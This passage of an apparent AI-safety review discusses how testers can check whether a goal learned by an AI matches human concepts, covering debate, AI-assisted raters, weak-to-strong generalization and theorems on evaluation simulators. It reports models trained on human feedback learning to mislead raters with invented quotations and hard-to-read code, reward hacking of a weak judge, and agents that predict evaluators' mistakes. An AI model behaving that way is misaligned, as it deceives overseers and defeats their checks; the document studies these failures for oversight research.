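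To show how this might work, they added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model, and trained only the list of numbers that represents the word. For one such word, which they write as "good" with a small m for "machine", they had Gemma score its own answers to many requests and trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they then asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good" in this sense, Gemma refused to give one, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. They thus learned a little about what "good" amounts to for Gemma, which the ordinary English word would have hidden.

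A new word could protect raters from a similar mistake. Suppose an agent's new model has a category that covers nearly all human beings and also some closely knit groups that act as one. If the tester calls this category "person", raters will tend to assume they know what it means, whereas with a made-up word like "plim" they would have to ask. Hewitt and colleagues make this point about a "sentiment neuron" that researchers found in a language model in 2017. The neuron tracked the mood of a text fairly well, but with a new label it would have been easier for everyone to remember that it probably differed from sentiment in ways nobody had yet worked out.

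They concede that a long enough description in ordinary words might do the same job, but say it would be as clumsy as describing a house every time one wanted to mention it. They add that short words combine easily, as in "houseboat". They also admit that having a word for something isn't the same as understanding it. A learner can only pick up concepts slightly beyond their present reach, which is one reason to teach chess concepts to champions. Because of this limit, a tester might find only a few people able to learn a difficult concept, and their values may not be typical.

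Models can sometimes help write the lessons for raters. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, and asked Gemma to explain each one. They tested every explanation by substituting it for the word and measuring whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. On average, the words produced 92% of the intended change and the longer explanations produced 83%.

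Gemma listed "lack" among its synonyms for a word that meant "in a single sentence". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and had a similar effect on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. It passed the test but would be useless in a lesson for raters. The test could still catch the opposite fault, an explanation of "plim" that sounds clear to people but doesn't match how the agent uses the category. Passing would show that the raters had learned the agent's concept, but they would still have to decide whether a goal about people should count plims.

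### Assistance on questions with known answers

An assistant can help raters without teaching them a new concept. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) asked people to check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by an AI system. They also built an AI that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a rating. It rated each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of ratings that agreed as its confidence. People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, so the researchers gave people those sentences and let the AI rate the rest.

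| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| People on the 280 hardest for the AI, AI on the rest | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The gain in the last row came from showing raters only search results and quotations. When they also saw the AI's reasoning, rating or confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that steered them towards an answer began to do harm. A tester therefore has to keep checking that a good form of assistance still works.

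Evidence is less useful when raters can't tell what it implies. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. One topic was mirror life, which raises the same problem of handedness as the mirrored dog. The researchers first asked people for their opinions, and made sure that about half started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

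Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer. The debate result is encouraging, but that group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The two groups also ended only 9 points apart, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 100 people in each. Combining several people's verdicts after a debate, with more weight for confident ones, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

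Even that was far below the accuracy of some of the weaker AI models working alone. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right answer about 85% of the time before it saw any debate, and the debates seemed to make it slightly less accurate. Someone who only wanted correct answers about supersonic aircraft would do better to ask the model. A tester can't rely on a model's answers in this way when judging a transferred goal, because the test is supposed to examine how an AI applies the concept.

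Earlier experiments also had mixed results. Carro and colleagues report that short debates in 2022 failed to help people answer questions about a passage, while a 2023 study found that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without such an advantage, debate hasn't reliably beaten simply asking the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems instead work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work on four oversight games. In that work, debate did best when the overseer was weaker by a fixed amount, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

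Debaters can settle some disputes by quoting a hidden text. But they can quote the machine's manual at length without settling whether Tom arrived in Leeds alive.

### Teachers that learn to win approval

Assistance becomes riskier if the assistant learns from the verdicts it influences. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with language models that are small and old by current standards. It used the standard method of training on human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that a simulated evaluator rates highly. One model answered questions about long passages and defended its choices, and another wrote computer programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

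Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before this training and 65.1% afterwards, often with confidence. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent favourable quotations. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the few simple tests people tended to try. Nobody had asked either model to mislead anyone. The tight time limits probably made people easier to fool, but raters judging a case from unfamiliar physics would lack knowledge as well as time.

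An opposing critic can slow this process. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge was a weaker AI instead of a person. The researchers trained a model to write solutions to mathematics problems that the judge would accept. In a second version, the model also learned to play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with the critic than without it, when its approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained it directly on the correct answers.

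This worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think players will probably exploit the judge in some such way unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words fixed the problem but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Anyone who has two teachers address a panel of raters faces the same trade-off, and a limit will favour whichever side has the shorter argument.

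### People may learn more slowly than the machine

Christiano and colleagues set these difficulties aside to see whether teaching would work under ideal conditions. They imagine honest AI assistants that speed up everything people do to understand the world, including study, experiments and argument, which they call "doing science". In their example of a vault that protects a diamond, people with such assistants would recognise many tricks they would otherwise have missed. People could then use these tricks to train the AI's reporter, and an evaluation simulator that had learned only what people used to believe would get some of these cases wrong.

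Their counterexample concerns how much effort learning takes. The AI's predictor learned through gradient descent, which makes huge numbers of small changes to a network to reduce its errors. No one has to understand these changes, whereas people learn through changes they do understand. There is no reason to expect the two processes to produce the same knowledge for the same effort. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a system able to explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more effort to train than one that only predicts its shape.

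If so, the lessons will lag behind. An evaluation simulator could then answer as well-taught people would and fit every label they had supplied, but still miss a theft that depended on something they had not yet learned. The argument assumes tight limits on resources, since Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more than training the AI without it. A tester who needs verdicts on a few hundred cases might accept using far more resources per case. But an agent that keeps learning may have a newer model by the time the raters understand the old one.

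Their next proposal, imitative generalization, tries to let people benefit from gradient descent directly. It has three steps:

1. Define a space of changes that people could make to their own picture of the world.
2. Train a model to predict how people, with AI assistants, would make forecasts after adopting any given change.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable.

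People then adopt the winning change and use it to label cases. But the search rewards only good forecasts, so people could learn a lot from it and still end up with an ontology mismatch, in which their concept of a diamond is lost or altered.

### Was the rater corrected or persuaded?

Suppose 40 of 100 raters say Tom arrived in Leeds alive. A teacher then explains that every living body replaces many of its atoms over the years, and introduces the word "carry-over" for a person's relation to their later self when the arrangement of their atoms survives but the atoms don't. Now 70 raters say he did. The transferred goal matches their verdict, so its score rises from 40 to 70.

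If the question of Tom's survival had a known answer, the tester could check whether the 30 had moved towards it. Without one, a good lesson and skilled persuasion produce the same numbers. A lesson corrects people to the extent that it would have moved fewer of them if the taught answer had been wrong, whereas persuasion would have moved about as many.

When the answers are known, we can measure this difference. Suppose an assistant is right on half of its cases, and raters adopt its answer 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The probability that an adopted answer is right is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, hardly better than a coin toss. If raters adopted only 20% of its wrong answers, the probability would be 80%. Jain and colleagues found something close to this ideal on their 280 difficult sentences, where evidence without the AI's opinion helped people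 when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong.

Tom's case may have no right answer, and then it makes no sense to ask what raters would have done if the lesson had been wrong. The lesson teaches a true fact, that bodies replace their atoms. It also uses the word "carry-over" for both slow replacement and sudden rebuilding. The shared name encourages raters to treat the two alike, although they were supposed to decide for themselves whether to do so. A tester could teach one group only the fact and another group both the fact and the word. If the fact alone changes the verdicts of 5 raters in 100 and the word changes those of another 25, most of the change came from a suggestion about how to classify the case.

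The new verdicts would still have some value, because people sometimes change their minds about what matters after hearing a good comparison, and are often glad of it later. But a tester who calls this change a correction is assuming, on the raters' behalf, that the comparison is fair.

The source of the lesson also matters. If the agent's model supplied the concept of carry-over, and the transferred goal relies on it, raters who have learned the concept will tend to agree with the goal. Holding out a case ensures that its verdict didn't shape the goal, but the goal can still shape the verdict through the lesson. At the least, the tester should report the untaught group's score of 40 beside the taught group's 70, and have someone who doesn't know what the goal implies about Tom write the lesson.

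### What the checks can't detect

The most obvious safeguard is to have two teachers argue opposite sides. One argues that Tom arrived alive and the other that he died in London, and each can point out the other's false claims and omissions. The tester can check whether one teacher is more skilful by having them switch sides with a new group of raters.

| Share saying Tom arrived alive | A argues "alive", B argues "dead" | B argues "alive", A argues "dead" |
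|---|---|---|
| Raters follow the better teacher | 70% | 30% |
| Raters respond to the arguments | 70% | 70% |

The second row still doesn't show that the raters were right. One position can be easier to defend, no matter who defends it, because its best argument is short or flattering, or because the strongest objection takes a year of physics to follow. Two teachers can also share a blind spot, especially if they are copies of the same model. If neither has thought about what a mirrored dog can eat, their debate won't bring it up. Raters who hear a debate about an indeterminate case will also usually pick a winner if the tester asks for one.

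Letting the raters discuss the case afterwards is unlikely to help. In Carro and colleagues' experiment with groups of people, accuracy was 63.0% after reading a debate and 62.2% after discussing it. In their panels of seven copies of one AI model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). In panels of different models with different personas, the rates were 11.1% for right answers and 27.8% for wrong ones. If people behave at all like these models, discussion among raters who all had the same teacher could make a mistaken verdict look unanimous.

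A delayed test can catch another kind of persuasion. The tester asks the same raters about Tom a month later, with no teacher present. If the share who say he is alive has dropped from 70% to 45%, much of the teaching's effect probably came from the teacher's manner or a wish to please. The raters may also have forgotten a sound argument, so the tester should ask whether they still remember the facts. The delayed test can't detect a mistake that lasts, and people can hold a false belief for decades.

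Asking about new cases has a similar weakness. Raters who have understood a concept should apply it where the teacher never did, as the grandmasters did with their second set of puzzles. Carro and colleagues tested this by having people read a debate on one question and then answer a related one. Accuracy was 58.4%, with a margin of error that included 50%, so it isn't clear that anything carried over. Even a clear success would only show that the raters had learned something coherent, not necessarily something true. Someone convinced that supersonic aircraft never existed would also give consistent but wrong answers to a series of related questions.

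The remaining option is to mix in cases with known answers without telling the raters. In half of these cases, the teacher should argue for the wrong answer as well as it can. The tester then counts changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong separately, because they can cancel out in an average. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a true or false belief to start from, its overall accuracy fell only slightly after the debates, from 52.3% to 50.8%. But accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, so the debates mostly strengthened the belief it started with.

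This is the only check that measures correction itself, but it can overstate how well raters resist false lessons. Even if raters resist all 40 wrong lessons in a test, such lessons could still succeed up to 7% of the time. A teacher that recognises the test cases may also argue honestly on those and less honestly elsewhere. And a rater can resist a false lesson about supersonic aircraft partly because it conflicts with other things the rater knows about planes, airports and the 1970s, but the rater may have no comparable knowledge to check a lesson about carry-over against.

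## What a high score says about cases nobody could judge

Suppose a tester has 300 held-out cases with clear verdicts, and a transferred goal agrees with all of them. If the goal's true error rate were 1%, it would match all 300 verdicts only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. With 3,000 cases and no mistakes, the limit would be about 0.1%.

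This limit applies only to cases drawn the same way as the 300, all of which people could judge. If no rater could judge a case, the tester would have had no human verdict to compare with the goal's. The goal could be wrong about every such case and still get a perfect score.

| Share of future cases that nobody can judge | Highest overall error rate that fits the result |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
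| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 50.5% |

Testing more cases that people can judge hardly helps. If nobody can judge 10% of future cases, the transferred goal could still be wrong in all of that 10%, even after a million agreements with human verdicts.

The figures for an agent could be worse, because an agent searches for plans that its goal values highly instead of meeting cases at random. Imagine a goal that correctly values every plan people can judge, on a scale from 0 to 100, but gives 150 to one in every thousand plans, all of them plans that nobody can judge. An agent that compares 5,000 random plans has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one of these, and would then choose one. A random sample of 300 plans would probably contain none, and the tester would have to drop any it did contain.

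### A goal that predicts its evaluators

An evaluation simulator gives the answers its evaluators would approve, so it could pass such a test and still give wrong answers elsewhere. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about when training can produce an evaluation simulator.

One of their examples is an AI that checks code. An engineer labels snippets as correct or incorrect, and the AI earns a reward when its answer matches the label. Later it will have to check code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The AI may have learned to predict whether code is correct, or to predict whether the engineer would call it correct. If all the engineer's labels are right, the labels fit both possibilities equally well.

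Friedl and colleagues represent such situations as causal influence diagrams. These are networks of variables, like the Bayes nets in the work on the vault, with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and its reward. In another example, an AI answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the reward for an answer about sunshine can't depend directly on whether the sun shone.

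Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it gives the variable's true value, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee can make an honest decision that is false because his linesmen are right only 99% of the time, or because he wrongly believes that perfectly reliable linesmen have taken bribes. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. Developers could then get honesty by rewarding true answers, but only where they can tell which answers are true.

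### Two theorems about training

By the first theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. An agent is robustly capable if its behaviour earns the highest possible expected reward, even when conditions change.

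For example, the code-checking AI may be 95% sure that a snippet is faulty and 90% sure that the engineer will miss the fault. It will then earn the reward 90% of the time by answering "correct" and only 10% of the time by answering "faulty", so the dishonest answer is the more rewarding one. If the engineer instead mislabelled 10% of all snippets at random, "faulty" would match the label 86% of the time, and the honest answer would be more rewarding. Random errors are therefore much less harmful than a consistent blind spot.

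The result follows almost directly from the definitions. An agent that maximises its agreement with an evaluator will also agree with the evaluator's predictable mistakes. Real training doesn't produce perfect maximisers, so the theorem is best read as describing where training on flawed verdicts would lead as it improved.

Correcting all the verdicts used in training doesn't remove the danger. The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. A training method that is indifferent between agents that do perfectly in training may then produce an evaluation simulator. The proof compares a reward for giving the true answer with a reward for giving the evaluator's answer. Both rewards favour the same behaviour during training, so an agent that always pursues the second does perfectly, and an indifferent method may select it.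 Agents pursuing the two rewards behave differently only once the evaluator starts to make mistakes.

This theorem proves that a simulator is possible but doesn't give its probability. It applies only to indifferent methods, meaning those that could produce either agent as far as their developers know. If developers learned more about what training tends to produce, the theorem might no longer apply to their method. It also covers only methods that judge an agent by its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest getting another kind of feedback from interpretability tools, which examine the inside of a network.

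The first theorem inherits further conditions from earlier work by Richens and Everitt. It holds for almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward, provided that the best behaviour depends on the circumstances and that the decision affects the reward only directly. An AI that answers questions can meet the last condition, but an agent that earns its reward by changing the world does not.

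Both proofs also assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and that developers and agent share a language for referring to them. Friedl and colleagues set aside ontology mismatch, where these assumptions fail, but they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's world model. Their setting is therefore easier than one where the agent's world model has changed. The engineer and the AI mean the same thing by "correct", though the engineer is worse at recognising it. An agent that now represents the world as atoms may have no variable for "person".

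The second theorem is still relevant to such an agent. A method guaranteed to work for every pair of world models must also work when the two models share all their variables, and the theorem shows that no indifferent method that relies on behaviour can guarantee this. A method might still work for one particular pair of models.

The proofs don't cover indeterminate cases, because every variable in the proofs has a true value. If people's verdicts are decisions about how to extend a concept, a system that correctly predicts what they would decide may be just what they want. Even then, it would need to predict what they would decide if they knew the facts, rather than what they would say after watching a misleading video.

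### What this means for a test

The theorems are about training, but they also imply that a test can't distinguish an honest goal from an evaluation simulator where all the verdicts are right, because both give the same answers. A tester who thought the two equally likely beforehand should still think so after 300 answers that agree with the verdicts.

Mistaken verdicts can bias the test towards the simulator. In this example, the engineer judges 300 snippets of code and, in the last two rows, wrongly approves 12 of them.

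| How the tester scores the answers | Honest system | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| By the engineer's verdicts, all of them right | 100% | 100% |
| By the engineer's verdicts, 12 of them wrong | 96% | 100% |
| By the true answers, when the engineer gets 12 wrong | 100% | 96% |

The last row requires someone who knows more than the engineer, such as a programmer who planted the bugs. A tester could do the same with two groups of people, by producing a goal from laypeople's verdicts and testing it on cases that laypeople get wrong but biochemists can judge. A goal that agrees with the biochemists on these cases isn't simulating laypeople, but it might be simulating better-informed people. A tester could detect that only in cases that the biochemists also get wrong.

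How much a tester should worry about simulation depends on where the goal came from. Anyone can read the near-identity rule for counting people and see that it contains no model of a rater, though it can still fail on an unforeseen case, as it did with the artificial leg. A network that learned its goal from thousands of verdicts is harder to inspect, and it could have reached a high score by learning to predict the people who gave those verdicts.

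### From one new case to an oracle

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, by Alex Flint and his co-authors, supposes that some method can extend a guarantee from cases people can judge to cases they can't, and looks for unbelievable consequences.

One example is the question of whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology. The easy set contains essays that use only a child's vocabulary. People can always tell when an essay belongs to this set and can answer the question about it correctly. A program that has learned to translate Hungarian into English may keep track of an essay's topic in its intermediate calculations. The method uses the labelled easy essays to search these calculations for a way to answer the question about other essays.

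The method must meet two requirements. It has to be conservative, which means that it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no". The opposite mistake is allowed, so a system that always answered "no" would qualify. It also has to be helpful, which means that it answers "yes" for at least one essay outside the easy set. The argument then has five steps:

1. Begin with the easy set E₀, and call the essays in it that people have labelled "yes" B₀.
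2. Apply the method to get a larger range of "yes" answers, B₁. Every essay in B₁ really is about astrology, because the method is conservative. At least one of them lies outside E₀, because the method is helpful.
3. Combine B₀ and B₁. Neither contains a mistake, so the combination doesn't either.
4. Add the new essays to the easy set, labelled "yes", and train a new predictor on whatever data might reveal more.
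5. Repeat until no essay about astrology remains outside the set.

At the end, the answer for every remaining essay is "no", so a method that could safely extend a concept by a single case has become an oracle that can answer every case correctly. This also requires a suitable predictor to exist at every stage, which Flint and his co-authors assume.

They find no contradiction in this, but doubt that such an oracle is possible because of what it would have to know. People often adjust their concepts when they meet something unfamiliar, and how they adjust them depends on what they want. Flint describes a paragliding event where the distinction between licensed and unlicensed pilots mattered for legal and practical reasons. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. There were several sensible ways to classify this pilot, and the people there chose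 according to their goals.

An oracle that extended "licensed pilot" to such cases would have to know those goals. But it started from a small set of answers to factual questions, which deliberately contained no information about values. Flint and his co-authors ask where that information came from.

The method could try to avoid the problem by stopping before it reached cases where people would want to adjust their concepts. But people adjust a concept when it no longer serves their goals, so knowing when to stop also requires knowing what they value. Flint and his co-authors conclude that no method can give both guarantees from a limited set of easy cases. They call the work early-stage and say they have no formal impossibility result. They also haven't proved that the repeated steps would ever reach the oracle.

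### Does repetition add anything?

One reader showed that the steps could go on forever without achieving much. Suppose the easy set is limited to essays of under 100,000 characters. The method can extend it by ignoring one space at the end of an essay, which adds some essays that are one character longer. In the next round it can ignore two spaces, and so on. Each round meets both requirements, but the method has learned only to ignore trailing spaces.

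Flint agreed that it might be better to require each round to solve some percentage of the remaining cases. If each round solved 10%, fewer than 1% would remain after 44 rounds. But a method that can do this is much less plausible than one that adds a single case.

Several readers objected that repetition can't create information. Someone who has already drawn every conclusion that the labelled essays support learns nothing by using those conclusions to label more essays. The argument seems to make progress because the conservative guarantee makes each new label as certain as the original ones. With a realistic guarantee, errors build up. If each round has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake, the chance of completing 100 rounds without one is only 37%.

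Flint suggested that a tester could strengthen an imperfect guarantee by using several systems with different sensors and accepting a "yes" only when they all agree. If two systems each wrongly answer "yes" in 1% of cases and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.01%. If they share a blind spot, both could still be wrong in 1%. A reader gave an example of an endless supply of different predictors that share a blind spot, so using them together is no safer than using one.

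The objection about information is correct, but it doesn't refute Flint. He also doubts that repetition could work, and he takes this as a reason to think the method can't exist. He adds that the rounds might be steps in one long calculation that works out what the original labels implied. If so, the issue is how much easy cases can imply about very different ones.

In the worst case, a high score may imply nothing about cases nobody could judge. The reader who gave the example of the spaces also proposed describing two possible worlds in which each easy case has the same label in both, but one distant case has different answers. A method given only those labels can't be right about the distant case in both worlds, so a safe method must not answer "yes". Friedl and colleagues' second proof is similar but uses two rewards instead of two worlds. Flint replied that the same reasoning would show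 that nobody can learn to tell cats from dogs using labelled photos, which is clearly false.

Both of them have a point. Labelled photos never guarantee the right answer for a new photo, but people can reasonably expect it if the new photo is similar to the labelled ones. Likewise, a tester with 300 agreements can reasonably expect the right answer in similar cases, but has no guarantee of it. One reader suggested that a system could become less confident as it moves away from the labelled cases. This creates no paradox, but it gives up the safety guarantee that Flint was investigating.

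### Clear cases and the answer "ambiguous"

Another objection is that the argument changes the set of cases halfway through. At first it includes only cases where the question has a definite answer. For a diamond in a vault, this would exclude the case where someone grinds the diamond to dust. But the puzzle about values depends on cases like the foreign pilot, where it isn't clear what the question means. Without those cases, the oracle needs to know a great deal about diamonds and vaults but perhaps not much about values. There could still be many definite cases that people can't label, such as when a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake.

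This makes the oracle less mysterious, but it must still identify the definite cases. Flint's mirrored dog was meant to show that doing so is hard without knowing what people value.

A reader suggested that the system doesn't need to draw this line precisely. It could recognise easy cases, solve some of the hard ones that have definite answers, and answer "ambiguous" for the rest. An agent protecting a diamond would then need only one plan that gets a clear "yes", and could ignore arrangements of atoms that might or might not count as a diamond.

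An agent that treats a clear case as ambiguous loses an option, but one that treats an ambiguous case as a clear "yes" may carry out a plan that people would have rejected. A rough idea of what people value could therefore be enough, as long as the agent leans towards "ambiguous". It can't lean too far, because an agent that called everything outside the easy set ambiguous would be safe but no more useful than the people who labelled the cases.

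Testers can check part of this by including cases that informed raters call unanswerable. If the goal never gives a clear "yes" on 300 of them, it probably does so on fewer than 1% of similar cases. This check misses ambiguous cases that raters mistake for clear ones.

### Evidence from easy and hard questions

Current methods are not good at recognising questions without an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting true answers out of a language model on a mix of solutions to school mathematics problems and political statements about what ought to be done. They wanted the methods to give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. They measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the mathematics, which would be about 50% for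 a method that was equally confident about both. None of the methods that worked without correct labels for these questions reached 60%, although some were good at ranking right solutions above wrong ones.

The methods included easy-to-hard generalization, training a system on questions people can check in the hope that it will also do well on questions they can't. In one version, the researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity as it read statements about which of two numbers was larger, then used the classifier to judge the mathematics solutions.

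Irrelevant features easily misled most of the methods. Accuracy generally fell by more than 10 percentage points when the text mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. When the researchers asked whether public statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Canavan and colleagues think earlier tests made the methods look too good because they used only questions with well-defined answers and lacked such distractions. They warn that a method could fail without anyone noticing on questions whose answers nobody knows.

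Other experiments have been more encouraging. In 2023 Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4-level model using only the answers of a much weaker GPT-2-level model. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the strong model closed a substantial part of the gap between its teacher's performance and its own full ability. One proposed explanation is that training stops before the strong model has absorbed all its teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a theory in which the strong model outperforms its teacher because it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes. Friedl and colleagues' first theorem is about agents that do fit them, so it is compatible with these results. Together, the theorem and these results suggest that a student could lose its advantage if it became better at predicting its teacher.

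Researchers usually measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people reached 0.23 in seven days with small models, where 1 is full recovery. A group of AI agents then reached 0.97 in a total of 800 hours. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished in production. The agents also had access to a server that scored their attempts, and because scoring requires correct answers, nobody could build such a server for cases that no one can judge.

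In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) address the evaluator's mistakes by telling the model during training how reliable each piece of feedback is, then asking it to answer as if for a stricter evaluator than any in training. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. It earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting one, and a label gave the size of the second reward. The researchers then tested the model with a label for an evaluator who gave no reward for accepting wrong answers.

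The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for ordinary training on the same rewards. That average covers six runs in which the method worked and three in which it failed. In a second experiment, labels made a model trained on politically biased articles more even-handed, raising its score from 49.8% to 64.8%. The original model, which had never seen the biased articles, scored 82.0%. Labels therefore recovered only part of the lost even-handedness, even though the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with the feedback.

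The distance between easy and hard cases matters too. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, and divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty. They trained models on one level at a time. Training on easy questions helped most with questions of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. This conflicts with some earlier studies, including one that found easy training data almost as good as hard data. Kordi and colleagues used small models by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters, but the pattern was similar at every size they tried.

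On most datasets, human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, barely correlated with how hard the questions were for models. So a tester can't assume that a case slightly too hard for people to judge is only slightly harder for the system than the cases they can judge.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) comes closest to the problem of a changed world model. It compares harder versions of a task with versions that require the same procedure but represent it differently. With nearly all the training methods, training on easy versions improved performance on harder ones. When the representation changed, the benefit was close to zero or negative, although much more carried over when training was done in two stages. The researchers could still look up the correct answers in the new representation.

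A tester can run a similar experiment on a method for transferring goals. The method would produce a goal from verdicts on easy cases, and the tester would score that goal separately at each level of difficulty, up to the hardest cases that experts can judge. If agreement fell from 98% to 90% and then to 75%, the tester would have good reason to distrust the goal on even harder cases. Steady agreement at 98% would be more reassuring, especially if some of the cases used unfamiliar representations. But it would be weak evidence about a case like the foreign pilot's, which was easy to understand and hard only because nobody had yet decided what counts as a licence.
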